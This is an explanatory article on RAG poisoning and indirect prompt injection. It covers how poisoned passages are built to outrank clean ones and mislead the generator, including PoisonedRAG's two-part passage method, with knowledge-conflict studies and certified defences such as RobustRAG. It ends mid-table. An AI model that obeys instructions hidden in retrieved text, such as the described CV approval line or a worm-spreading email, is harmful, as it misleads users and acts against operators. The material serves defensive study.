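# Hijacking retrieval-augmented generation to change how a language model behaves

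## How retrieved text changes the behaviour of a fixed model

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a document store, called the corpus, for text related to a question. It then gives the text and the question to a language model, called the generator, which writes the answer. A research team at Facebook, now Meta, introduced RAG in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). Developers use it to supply facts that the model's training did not cover, such as recent news or a company's internal rules.

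The answer depends on the text that the search returns, so anyone who can influence that text can influence the answer. In a retrieval hijack, an attacker makes the system behave as they want by manipulating what it retrieves. The attack does not change the generator's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds to any input.

### From a question to an answer

Before any question arrives, the system prepares the corpus. It cuts each document into passages, which it stores and retrieves as single units. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 152 papers, reports that overlong passages bury their central point and very short ones break up the meaning. An embedding model then turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings.

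When a question comes in, the system embeds it too, and a component called the retriever scores passages against it. In the 2020 paper, the score is the inner product, which is calculated by multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but if they had only two, a question at (0.8, 0.6) and a passage at (0.6, 0.8) would score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, while a passage at (−0.6, 0.8) would score zero. The paper then makes the probability of choosing passage z for question x proportional to exp(d(z)·q(x)), where one neural network produces the passage embedding d(z) and another produces the question embedding q(x).

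The retriever returns the k highest-scoring passages, called the top-k. Many systems then re-rank the results with a second, finer model. The system adds the remaining passages to the prompt alongside the question, and the generator answers.

Suppose an employee asks a company assistant how long staff have to file a travel expense claim, and the system retrieves three passages from a corpus of four, A to D. Someone with access to the shared drive then adds a fifth, E. The scores are invented.

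| Passage | Score | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: how to fill in the travel expense form | 0.81 | 1 | 2 |
| B: which travel expenses the company repays | 0.77 | 2 | 3 |
| C: staff must file travel claims within 60 days | 0.72 | 3 | 4 |
| D: where to park at head office | 0.31 | 4 | 5 |
| E (added): the deadline for travel expense claims is 10 days | 0.86 | – | 1 |

Before E is added, the generator receives A, B and C and can answer "60 days". Afterwards it receives E, A and B. Passage C is still in the corpus, unaltered, but it no longer reaches the generator. E is now the only text in the prompt that mentions a deadline, so the likely answer is "10 days". E is a poisoned passage, meaning one that an attacker places or alters so that the system retrieves it and produces different output. Any score above 0.72 for E would have pushed C out. With k set to four, C would have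 stayed in the prompt beside E, and the generator would have had two conflicting deadlines.

### Why fixed weights allow changed behaviour

A language model's output depends on its weights and its prompt. If θ stands for the weights, s for the developer's instructions, x for the question and z₁ to z_k for the retrieved passages, the model produces an answer y with probability p_θ(y | s, x, z₁, …, z_k). Swapping one passage changes the probabilities of the possible answers even though θ stays the same. RAG is useful because a new passage can update the system's answers without retraining.

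Retrieved text can change more than the facts a model states. A model can also pick up a new task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. In *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, a catalogue of risks from general-purpose AI, Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) note that researchers do not understand well how in-context learning works, and that people have used it to bring back behaviour that developers had trained a model to avoid.

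The model also receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved passages as one sequence of tokens (word fragments), with no separate channel for reference text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compared this weakness with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a command into a form field and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never treats the field's contents as a command. Language models have no equivalent guarantee, because they only predict the next token from the text so far. Training models to prioritise the developer's instructions, or marking which text is data, lowers the risk, but David C thought it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate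 it.

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) coined the term indirect prompt injection for instructions hidden in content that a model reads, rather than typed by its user. For example, a job applicant might hide a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening system to approve the candidate. Greshake and colleagues compared processing untrusted retrieved text to running a stranger's program.

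A poisoned passage can therefore contain either a false statement that the generator repeats, as passage E does, or an instruction that the generator carries out.

### When retrieved text contradicts training

The generator often has a trained answer for public facts, though not for something like a company's filing deadline. When the retrieved text contradicts that answer, researchers call it a knowledge conflict. Early experiments created such conflicts by swapping one name in a passage for another, and models frequently gave their trained answer anyway. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to clumsy editing of the passages. For example, a sentence about the capital of the United States may still mention the Washington Monument after an editor replaces "Washington D.C." with "London".

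They built more coherent conflicts. First they asked each model a question without documents and recorded its answer and supporting background. Then they chose a contrary answer and had ChatGPT write a fluent passage supporting it. They used a classifier to check that each passage supported its answer, and discarded questions on which a model changed its answer after seeing its own background text. Eight models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, then chose between their original answer, the contrary answer and "uncertain". They reported the memorisation ratio, f_m / (f_m + f_c), where f_m is the number of original answers chosen and f_c is the number of contrary ones.

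On PopQA, a set of questions about named entities, the ratio was between 1.7% and 15.8% when both passages in the prompt supported the contrary answer. It rose to between 43.0% and 65.4% when one passage supported the model's trained answer and the other supported the contrary one. Adding a second contrary passage lowered the ratio from 65.4% to 50.3% for GPT-4 and from 43.0% to 30.0% for ChatGPT. The order of the passages had a large effect on some models. The smallest Llama 2 model kept its trained answer 33.3% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 82.8% when the contrary passage came first, while GPT-4's results barely changed.

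On PopQA, all eight models usually followed a false passage when it appeared alone, but the same passage succeeded about half the time when a true one appeared beside it. In the expense example, pushing C out of the top three may therefore matter as much as getting E in.

A model that yielded to a contrary passage was sometimes correcting its own error, because some of these passages were true. Xie and colleagues kept questions that the models had initially answered wrongly, and GPT-4 was wrong on 48.7% of PopQA without documents.

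Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, removed that ambiguity by counting only questions that a model had answered correctly without documents. They edited one assertion in a passage to support a chosen wrong answer and measured how often the model switched to that answer, which they called the misleading rate. They also compared strict instructions, which made the documents the primary source of truth even where they seemed mistaken, with soft instructions, which allowed the model to override them. The table gives the rates on TriviaQA-RC, a general-knowledge question set, averaged over three positions of the false answer in the text.

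| Systems | Strict instruction | Soft instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 20.3% | 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.9% | 5.9% |
| Seven commercial-interface models, mean | 21.9% | 9.8% |
| Four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, mean | 37.0% | 24.5% |
| Four search agents trained by reinforcement learning, mean | 48.0% | 37.6% |

The strict instruction produced the higher rate for every system at every position. Each system has its own set of questions, so comparisons between systems are only rough. The search agents' result is still concerning because these models were trained specifically to look things up, yet they switched to the planted answer in more than a third of cases even with permission to disregard it. A false answer had the largest effect on average when it was near the end of the text. Human annotators checked 1,000 of the edits and passed 88.1% on every criterion.

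*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), a study by an independent researcher, reports much higher rates. It put a single contradicting sentence before each of 450 PopQA questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 still followed it 98.7% of the time on the most popular third of the questions, so the obscurity of the questions does not explain the high rates. Differences in the instructions and passages more likely explain the gap between the two studies, though neither tested this directly. Jeripity Venkata gave no instruction about which source to prefer and used a single sentence with no surrounding text to contradict it, whereas an edited passage may keep details that fit the original answer.

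Instructions can lower the rate. On 100 of the questions, Jeripity Venkata told the models that the document might contain errors and that they should use their own knowledge. The rate fell to 6.1% for GPT-5.5, 7.6% for Claude and 11.8% for Gemini, but only to 50.6% for Llama 4 Maverick and 70.8% for DeepSeek V3.

Telling a model to ignore retrieved text does not fully protect it. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) gave GPT-5.2 full passages and told it to answer from its own knowledge alone. It gave its trained answer 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with that answer, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. Stronger and weaker wordings of the instruction changed the overall level but not this order. The questions came from collections in which more than one answer has real support, so a switch was not always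 an error. Even so, a well-written passage had far more effect than the single sentence in the other experiment, and an attacker can write such a passage. An operator who gives this instruction also loses the benefit of retrieval.

Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, put that dilemma into a formula. Let π be the share of questions for which the retrieved context is right. Any fixed rule for handling conflicts, such as "follow the context", then has an expected score of

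S(π) = π·S(1) + (1 − π)·S(0),

where S(1) is its score on right contexts and S(0) its score on wrong ones. A correct answer counts +1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0, scaled to 100. They tested this by keeping each question fixed and changing only the facts supplied with it. With the model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, methods that follow the context or leave the choice to the model scored 64 to 72 on right contexts and −57 to −74 on wrong ones.

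A system that scores 70 when its context is right and −65 when its context is wrong would average about 63 if 95% of its contexts were right (0.95 × 70 − 0.05 × 65). An attacker who poisons the context for a handful of chosen questions drives the score on those questions to −65 but barely changes the average. A good average score is therefore weak evidence that nobody has hijacked particular topics.

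Pham Van and Tran also found that a wrong context can stop a model from answering without leading it to a wrong answer. They gave Llama-3.1-8B wrong contexts for questions it had answered correctly without any context. It answered 12.0% correctly and 19.9% incorrectly, and mostly declined to answer the rest. When the researchers had the model write out what it had learned in training as separate notes before answering, the share of correct answers rose from 12.0% to 32.2%. For the Qwen model, it rose from 8.2% to 67.0%.

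### Training-data poisoning and jailbreaks

Two other kinds of attack produce similar symptoms. In training-data poisoning, the attacker corrupts a model's training material, which alters its weights. Gipiškis and colleagues describe backdoors of this kind, which an attacker plants during training or fine-tuning and exploits after release. Removing the bad document afterwards does not undo the training, whereas after a retrieval hijack, deleting the poisoned passage and any stored copies restores the old behaviour, if the operator can find them.

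The user is usually the victim of a retrieval hijack and may have asked an ordinary question, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker and writes prompts that get a model past its own safety rules. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws the same boundary, excluding jailbreaks that involve only the user's prompt and risks that lie only in the model's weights. The categories can still overlap, since a poisoned passage may contain jailbreak instructions.

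### Points of entry and kinds of change

An attacker needs some route by which text reaches the prompt. The main ones are these:

- Public web pages. The attacker publishes a page and uses search engine optimisation to lift it in the results. Greshake and colleagues found that text invisible to a page's human visitors could still steer the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser.
- Shared drives, wikis and code repositories, where one contributor's edit becomes everyone's reference text.
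- Email. An assistant that reads an inbox takes in whatever strangers send, with no search ranking to beat.
- Uploads and pasted text, such as the applicant's CV, or a snippet that a user copies from the attacker's website.
- Stored memory. Some assistants save parts of conversations and retrieve them later, so one poisoned entry can return in future sessions.
- The retriever itself. An attacker who tampers with its training can make a trigger, a word or topic in the question, bring up chosen passages. Weights do change here, but they are the retriever's and not the generator's.

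Research has concentrated on adding text to the corpus. Of the 64 attack papers that Xu and colleagues collected, 42 study planting material before retrieval, five study manipulating the retrieval step, and 16 study extracting private data from the corpus, which is a different aim from changing the system's behaviour.

False answers are the most obvious result of a hijack. A hijack can also change the tone and slant of answers. Greshake and colleagues list undisclosed advertising, polarised content and selective use of sources. An attacker may want the system to refuse legitimate questions, which amounts to a denial of service. Other attacks seek private information, for instance by having an assistant coax personal details out of its user. If the model can call other software, a hijack may also cause it to take actions. Greshake and colleagues described an email assistant that reads a poisoned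 message and sends copies to other people, like a computer worm. Their demonstrations, on Bing's GPT-4-powered chat and on test applications, showed that such attacks were possible but did not measure how often they succeeded.

### Measuring success and describing the attacker

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of targeted questions on which the system produces the attacker's chosen output. It does not measure how the system behaves on other questions. Zhou and colleagues use a different measure, the "misleading rate", which excludes questions the model would have got wrong anyway.

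The difficulty of an attack depends partly on which questions it targets. Some experiments, such as those on PoisonedRAG, an attack that plants false facts, fix a list of questions in advance. Others target any future question on a topic, however it is worded. Xu and colleagues place 31 of the 64 attack papers they classify in a broader class that includes these topic-wide attacks and attacks that try to recover as much unknown content from the corpus as possible.

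Studies also differ in what they assume about the attacker. A white-box attacker knows the retriever's parameters and can calculate how each change of wording moves a passage's embedding towards the question's. A black-box attacker doesn't know them and has to guess, send trial queries or practise on a similar model. Practising on a similar model can be effective because, as Gipiškis and colleagues note, attacks developed on open models sometimes also work on closed ones. Both labels describe only what the attacker knows about the retriever. Whether the attacker can add text to the corpus is a separate assumption, and so is whether that text will both reach the top-k and sway the generator.

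## What theory says about when a hijack works and how it can be limited

Theoretical work on retrieval hijacks describes the attack as an optimisation problem, which shows what a poisoned passage must achieve. It also offers designs with a provable limit on the damage that a given number of poisoned passages can do.

### The attacker's problem

An attacker who can only add text to the corpus has to choose a small set of passages that make the system give chosen answers to chosen questions. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *HIJACKRAG*, wrote this as a maximisation. With the symbols slightly changed, it is

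maximise over M: Σᵢ 1[ G(xᵢ, R(xᵢ; C ∪ M)) = aᵢ ], for i = 1, …, N,

where

- x₁ to x_N are the chosen questions, and aᵢ is the answer the attacker wants for xᵢ;
- C is the corpus, M is the set of added passages, and C ∪ M is the corpus after the attack;
- R(x; C) is the top-k that the retriever returns from C for question x;
- G(x, R) is the generator's answer to x when it receives the passages R;
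- 1[…] equals one if the statement in brackets is true and zero if it is false.

The sum counts the questions on which the attack works, and dividing it by N gives the attack success rate. M can be tiny compared with C. For example, an attacker who targets 100 questions with five passages each adds 500 passages, while one standard test corpus built for the Natural Questions set holds about 2.7 million documents.

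Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot read the corpus, inspect the generator or send it questions. Without that access, the attacker cannot calculate the sum and so cannot maximise it directly. Some attackers also do not know which questions users will ask. For that case, *Glue pizza and eat rocks* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) replaces the sum with an average over the questions that users might ask, and uses existing documents in place of those questions.

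### Retrieval and influence

If none of the added passages reaches the top-k for a question x, then R(x; C ∪ M) is the same as R(x; C), the generator receives the same prompt as before, and the attack has no effect. At least one added passage must therefore score higher than the k-th best clean passage, which scored 0.72 in the expense example. Once in the prompt, the added passage must also lead the generator to the attacker's answer. Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025), in *RAGPart & RAGMask*, call these the retrieval condition and the generation condition.

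If the system would not have given the attacker's answer anyway, then

P(success) = P(retrieval) × P(influence | retrieval).

Suppose employees ask about the expense deadline in 100 different wordings. Passage E reaches the top three for 80 of them, and the assistant answers "10 days" to 60 of those 80. The probability of success is 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60. A defence that cut the probability of retrieval to 0.20 would reduce the probability of success to 0.15, even if the generator remained just as easy to mislead.

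The success rate can never exceed the smaller of the two factors, so a study that measures only one of them gives an upper limit on success. Pathmanathan and colleagues, for instance, count an attack as successful whenever the retriever returns at least one poisoned document, so their rates are not comparable with those of studies that check the final answer.

The influence factor also depends on what else is in the prompt, as Xie and colleagues' tests with a second contrary passage showed.

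### Why the two aims can conflict

Each passage has a single embedding, so text that persuades or instructs the generator can move the passage's embedding away from the question's if that text has little to do with the question. Text that closely imitates the question scores well in retrieval but may not change the generator's answer. The invented figures below show why an attacker may do best with a passage that gives up some similarity to the question for more influence on the answer.

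| Wording of the passage | P(retrieval) | P(influence given retrieval) | P(success) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly repeats the question | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Mostly persuades the generator | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Balances the two | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.56 |

Tan, Zhao and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to optimise a single text for the final output alone. The share of questions that retrieved the text and the share that produced the target output both stayed low, and the training loss fluctuated without settling. They then divided the text into a part optimised for retrieval, a fixed part stating what the attacker wants, and a part optimised to make the generator comply.

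Zhang and colleagues also use three parts. Their white-box version keeps the persuasive and instructing parts fixed and adjusts the retrieval part until the whole passage scores highly. Their ablation shows the effect of both conditions.

The conflict is probably milder for false facts. Passage E is about the expense deadline, so the same sentence both gives it a high score and supplies the wrong answer.

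### Proving a limit on the damage

A system that survives an attack in an experiment may still fail against a stronger one. Certified robustness is a proof that no attack within a stated limit can succeed. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, the first defence for RAG with such a proof.

The proof assumes that the attacker corrupts at most k′ of the k retrieved passages. The attacker may write anything in those passages, place them at any rank, and know every detail of the system, including the users' questions. Because the proof assumes the corrupted passages are retrieved, it bounds only the influence factor. A system is τ-robust on a question if its answer scores at least τ for every possible set of k′ corrupted passages. When a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0, the certified accuracy is the share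 of questions for which τ equals 1.

In an ordinary RAG prompt, one bad passage can change how the model treats the others. RobustRAG has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers, so each bad passage can corrupt only one of those answers.

For example, suppose that ten passages produce seven votes for the right answer to a multiple-choice question, one for a wrong answer and two abstentions. In the worst case, the attacker alters passages that produced votes for the right answer so that they produce votes for the wrong one instead.

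| Corrupted passages | Votes for the right answer | Votes for the wrong answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 1 | Right |
| 1 | 6 | 2 | Right |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | Right |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | Tie, no guarantee |

Each corrupted passage moves one vote from the leader to its rival, so the lead must exceed 2k′ to withstand k′ corrupted passages. Here the lead is six, which is enough to withstand two corrupted passages but not three.

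An attacker who adds passages has slightly less power, because the new passages push out the lowest-ranked ones, not ones the attacker chooses. Xiang and colleagues therefore count the votes of the k − k′ passages that remain and require a lead greater than k′. If both displaced passages had voted for the right answer, the remaining vote would be five to one, and the attacker's two votes would again make it five to three. If both had abstained, the final vote would be seven to three.

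Free text is harder to count, because "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG has two methods for it:

- **Keywords.** The system extracts keywords from each separate answer, counts each word at most once per answer, and drops words below a threshold. The model then answers from the surviving keywords, without seeing the passages. With a threshold of two and one poisoned passage, a false name that appears in no clean answer has a count of one and cannot survive. To certify a question, the researchers list every set of keywords that an attacker could cause to survive, run the model on each set and record the worst score.
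- **Token probabilities.** The system writes one answer, token by token, and adds up the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next token when it reads each passage separately. A probability cannot exceed one, so k′ poisoned passages can add at most k′ to any token's total. In the version for short answers, a token that leads by more than k′ on the clean passages will win whatever the attacker writes.

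### What the guarantee costs

Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG with ten passages per question, one of them corrupted. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly, using the voting version for multiple-choice questions and the keyword version for short answers. RealtimeQA contains questions about recent news.

| Model and question set | Clean, no defence | Clean, RobustRAG | Certified |
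|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, RealtimeQA multiple choice | 79.0 | 78.0 | 69.0 |
| Llama 2 7B, RealtimeQA short answers | 61.0 | 64.0 | 34.0 |
| Llama 2 7B, Natural Questions | 57.0 | 56.0 | 31.0 |
| Mistral 7B, RealtimeQA short answers | 69.0 | 71.0 | 38.0 |
| GPT-3.5, RealtimeQA multiple choice | 80.4 | 76.4 | 69.6 |
| GPT-3.5, RealtimeQA short answers | 65.4 | 56.4 | 37.8 |
| GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | 58.8 | 54.2 | 37.0 |

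Certified accuracy is a lower bound on a system's accuracy under attack, and for an ordinary system it is zero. With RobustRAG, the guarantee covers most of the multiple-choice questions but only about a third of the short-answer ones. RobustRAG did much better than this bound against the attacks that Xiang and colleagues ran. Under attack, Mistral with RobustRAG answered 72% of the RealtimeQA short-answer questions correctly, and no attack succeeded on more than 15% of questions in any test. Without the defence, planted instructions succeeded on up to 97% of short-answer questions.

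The certificate describes a system's performance on test questions. Calculating it requires the clean passages and the correct answer, so an operator cannot use it to check whether a particular user's question is protected. It is also weaker if the attacker can alter existing passages instead of adding new ones. In that case, Mistral's certified accuracy fell from 71% to 59% on multiple choice and from 38% to 28% on RealtimeQA short answers.

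Clean accuracy fell slightly for Llama 2 and by up to nine percentage points for GPT-3.5. The drop was larger for longer text. When GPT-3.5 wrote biographies, its quality score out of 100 fell from 76.6 to 59.4, and its certified score was 24.0.

Other researchers have found larger losses on short answers. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) compared the keyword version with undefended RAG on two short-answer sets and three models. The keyword version scored 6 to 10 points lower in five of the six comparisons.

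An operator can recover some accuracy by having the model read passages in small groups. In one test, groups of three removed a seven-point loss in accuracy. But a single bad passage then corrupts its whole group's answer, and certified accuracy falls. RobustRAG also took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG to answer.

### A bound on embeddings

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on the angle by which poisoned passages can move the system's chosen representation of the retrieved text, but reports no certified accuracy. The system retrieves K passages, forms every possible subset of n of them, and represents each subset by joining its passages' embeddings end to end. It chooses the subset most tightly surrounded by more than half of all the subsets, then gives the generator a weighted average of the embeddings in that subset.

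The method relies on clean subsets being in the majority. If ε passages are poisoned, this means

C(K − ε, n) > ½ · C(K, n),

where C(K, n) here stands for the number of ways to choose n items from K. The main experiments use K = 8 and n = 3, which gives 56 subsets. With one poisoned passage, 35 subsets are clean, but with two only 20 are, so the guarantee covers one bad passage in eight. A simple majority of passages would be a much weaker requirement.

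In tests with Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B on three question sets, PRA-RAG reduced the success rate of the PoisonedRAG attack from 18–48% to 0–3%. Accuracy without an attack fell by one to six points for Mistral and by five to fourteen for Vicuna.

The certificate adds little to those measurements. Across the attacks and models tested, the average bound ranged from 0.84 to 2.34 radians. Two representations 1.57 radians apart are at a right angle and have a cosine similarity of zero, so the higher bounds allow the attacker to replace the content almost entirely. The theorem also does not relate the angle to whether the answer is correct. To guarantee that the chosen subset is clean, the researchers must also assume that subsets containing a poisoned passage lie measurably apart from the clean ones.

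### When poisoned passages fill the top-k

All these guarantees depend on the number of poisoned passages, and nothing limits the attacker to one. An attacker who can add k passages that all outscore the clean ones controls all the retrieved text in the prompt. RobustRAG's certified accuracy on RealtimeQA short answers falls to zero when five of the ten passages are corrupt. Xiang and colleagues argue that even a person could not answer reliably from mostly malicious passages, and that an attacker is unlikely to capture most of a search engine's top results. The second argument is weaker for a shared drive or wiki, where one contributor may be able to add many documents.

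The guarantee depends on how many retrieved passages contain the answer, which may be far fewer than k. In the expense example, only passage C gives the true deadline. With k set to four, A and B abstain, and C ties with the poisoned passage E at one vote each. One poisoned passage is enough to remove the guarantee, even though the other three are clean.

Later defences try to tolerate more corruption by making assumptions about what poisoned passages look like. Shen and colleagues' ReliabilityRAG also answers from each passage separately. A second model then checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and the system keeps the largest set of passages whose answers do not contradict one another, breaking ties in favour of higher-ranked passages. If at most a fifth of the passages are corrupt and the contradiction checker makes few enough errors, the chance that a poisoned passage survives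 shrinks exponentially as k grows.

With GPT-4o-mini, ReliabilityRAG lost at most one point of performance without an attack on two short-answer datasets and a biography task. It performed better than RobustRAG when the researchers corrupted up to 20 of 50 passages, but they corrupted the lowest-ranked ones, which favors a method that gives more weight to high-ranked passages. The proof also assumes that a poisoned answer contradicts the clean ones, so an undisclosed advertisement added to an otherwise correct answer might go undetected.

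*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measures how each retrieved passage shifts the internal state of a separate model, and discards passages whose shifts differ from those of the majority. The paper proves that the remaining passages are all clean if fewer than half were poisoned, the shifts from clean passages cluster tightly, and those from poisoned passages lie far enough away. The proof allows for an error proportional to k/(k − 2k′), where k is the number of passages and k′ the number poisoned. For ten passages, this factor is 1.25 with one poisoned and 5 with four, so the shifts from clean passages must be much more similar as the number of poisoned passages rises. In tests with Mistral-7B, attacks succeeded on fewer than 14% of questions when up to two of ten passages were poisoned. With four or more, the system gave the attacker's answer more often than the correct one.

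A defence at the retrieval stage could reduce the number of bad passages before any vote. Pathmanathan and colleagues split each document into fragments, embed them separately and average the embeddings in different combinations, which dilutes the influence of a fragment written to get the document retrieved. They then keep the documents that appear most often across the resulting searches. A known voting guarantee would apply if the system kept only one document, but they note that this would make the system much less useful.

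### When the evidence is scattered

Separate answering works best when each useful passage contains the whole answer. Suppose a user asks where the director of a certain film was born. One passage names the director and another gives that person's birthplace. A model that reads either passage alone has to abstain or guess, so the right answer wins no majority even when all the top-k passages are clean. Pathmanathan and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that each relevant document is sufficient on its own and that the retriever finds enough of them.

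Quan and colleagues tested RobustRAG on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. RobustRAG's clean accuracy there was 16 to 21 points below that of undefended RAG across three models, compared with 6 to 11 points on Natural Questions. A single poisoned passage also succeeded more often, on 23% to 34% of HotpotQA questions compared with 6% to 18% of Natural Questions. Tan, Zheng and colleagues, however, found an 11-point loss in clean accuracy on HotpotQA with Vicuna-7B and none with Mistral-7B.

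Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that a single passage can answer. For questions that need more than one passage, they suggest splitting the question into simpler ones and applying RobustRAG to each. In the film example, the system would first vote on the director's name and then run a new search for the birthplace. An attacker could then target either search, and a wrong name from the first would make the second look up the wrong person's birthplace.

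## Experiments that plant false facts

The first experiments that planted passages in a corpus measured only whether a retriever would return them. Later experiments also measured how the planted text affected the generator's answer, and then reduced the number of passages an attacker needs from five per question to one.

### Passages that match many questions

Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, looked for passages that a retriever would return for questions the attacker had never seen. They assumed a white-box attacker who holds a sample of similar questions, x₁ to x_n. If d(a) is the embedding of a passage a and q(x) the embedding of a question x, the attacker searches for the passage that maximises

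(1/n) Σᵢ d(a)·q(xᵢ).

This equals the inner product of d(a) and the average question embedding, so the search moves the passage towards the centre of a group of questions. To make several passages, the researchers grouped questions with similar embeddings into clusters and built one passage for each.

They started each 50-token passage from ordinary text and changed it over 5,000 steps. At each step they picked a token at random and used the retriever's gradients to estimate which replacement would raise the average similarity most. The finished passages read unnaturally. The table gives the percentage of unseen questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, for which at least one planted passage reached the top 20.

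| Retriever | 1 passage | 10 passages | 50 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2 | 98.1 | 99.4 |
| Contriever, fine-tuned on search data | 0.5 | 52.5 | 80.9 |
| ANCE | 1.0 | 14.7 | 34.3 |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 0.0 | 3.8 | 18.8 |

With 500 planted passages, less than 0.02% of the corpus, every retriever in the table returned at least one of them for at least half of the test questions. The passages also worked on unfamiliar subjects. In a financial collection, at least one of fifty passages built from Natural Questions reached the top 20 results for 94.1% of questions.

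This attack depends on knowing the exact retriever, because its passages did not carry over to others. Passages built for one version of Contriever succeeded on fewer than 0.5% of questions with the other version, and on none with a different family of retriever. BM25, an older method that ranks passages by the words they share with the question, returned none of them.

Zhong and colleagues measured retrieval alone, without a generator. In one test, they began each passage with a fixed conspiracy claim about aircraft trails and optimised only the rest. Ten such passages reached the top 20 for 59.6% of questions, which would put the claim in front of many people using a search engine. The test does not establish that a language model would repeat the claim.

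*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) later tested the optimised passages on a complete RAG system. The retriever returned at least 97% of them, but the system gave the attacker's chosen answer to only 1% to 3% of questions, because the passages were optimised only for retrieval and contained no false answer for the generator to repeat.

### How PoisonedRAG builds a passage

Zou and colleagues designed their own attack to control the answer as well. The attacker chooses the target questions in advance, picks a wrong answer for each, and adds a few passages per question to the corpus, but cannot read the corpus or send questions to the generator. The attack has a black-box and a white-box version, and anyone can use the white-box version if the operator relies on a publicly released retriever. Zou and colleagues argue that planting text is realistic, citing an earlier estimate that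 an attacker could edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents.

Each planted passage consists of two parts joined end to end. For one part, the attacker has GPT-4 write about 30 words supporting the wrong answer, then shows a model this text alone and asks the target question. If the model does not give the wrong answer, the attacker generates new text, up to 50 attempts. The average was between 1.2 and 2.7 attempts per passage.

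The other part gets the passage retrieved. The black-box attacker simply uses the target question, because no text resembles a question more closely than the question itself. The white-box attacker starts from the question and swaps tokens to maximise

d(r ⊕ f)·q(x),

where r is the part being adjusted, f is the text supporting the false answer, and ⊕ joins the two. This optimisation took about 26 seconds per passage.

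One target question was when the Apple iPhone SE came out. The correct answer was March 31, 2016, and the researchers chose April 15, 2015 as the false one. The longer technical report, *PoisonedRAG* (2024), reproduces a black-box passage that repeats the question and then describes April 15, 2015 as the day Apple introduced the phone. In the standard test, the attacker adds five such passages, each worded differently. When a user asks the question, the retriever returns the five best matches, and the system instructs the generator to answer from them. GPT-4 gave the false date. The white-box passage replaces the question with a jumble of related and unrelated words, and GPT-4 gave the same false date.

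### PoisonedRAG's results

Zou and colleagues took 100 questions with short factual answers from each of three datasets: Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, which draws its questions from Bing searches. They used GPT-4 to generate wrong answers, which they checked by hand. For each question, they planted five passages, and the system used Contriever to retrieve the top five results. They tested eight generators: PaLM 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 2 and three sizes of Vicuna, an open model derived from Llama. The ranges below cover all eight.

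| Question set | Clean passages in corpus | Black-box success | White-box success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 88–97% | 94–99% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 93–99% | 91–99% |
| MS MARCO | 8,841,823 | 89–96% | 74–93% |

Knowing the retriever's parameters made little difference, because an attacker who knows the question can copy it into the planted text. Zhong and colleagues needed the parameters because they were targeting questions they had not seen.

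Some of the successes replaced answers that were already wrong. Without an attack, the system with PaLM 2 correctly answered 70 of the 100 questions from Natural Questions. With the black-box attack, it gave the attacker's answer to 97, so at least 67 answers must have changed from correct to the attacker's.

The attack also worked on a larger corpus of 21 million passages from all of English Wikipedia, where the black-box version succeeded on 94% to 100% of questions. Success fell to 73% to 87% on Self-RAG and CRAG, which assess the quality of retrieved text before using it, and to 52% to 72% on an agent that decides when to search.

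Other questions were almost unaffected. When the researchers asked 1,000 questions they had not targeted, the black-box passages reached the top five for 0.3% of them and changed none of the answers.

### What drives the success rate

Zou and colleagues also planted each part of the passage on its own. On Natural Questions with PaLM 2, the retriever returned every passage that only repeated the question, but the attack succeeded on 3% of questions. Passages containing only the false answer succeeded on 69%, although the retriever returned fewer than half of them. Passages with both parts succeeded on 97%. On HotpotQA, the false answer alone succeeded on every question, probably because a false statement about the people or places in a question closely resembles the question.

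The researchers then varied how many of the five passages in the prompt were planted. The table gives the black-box success rate as a percentage.

| Question set | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
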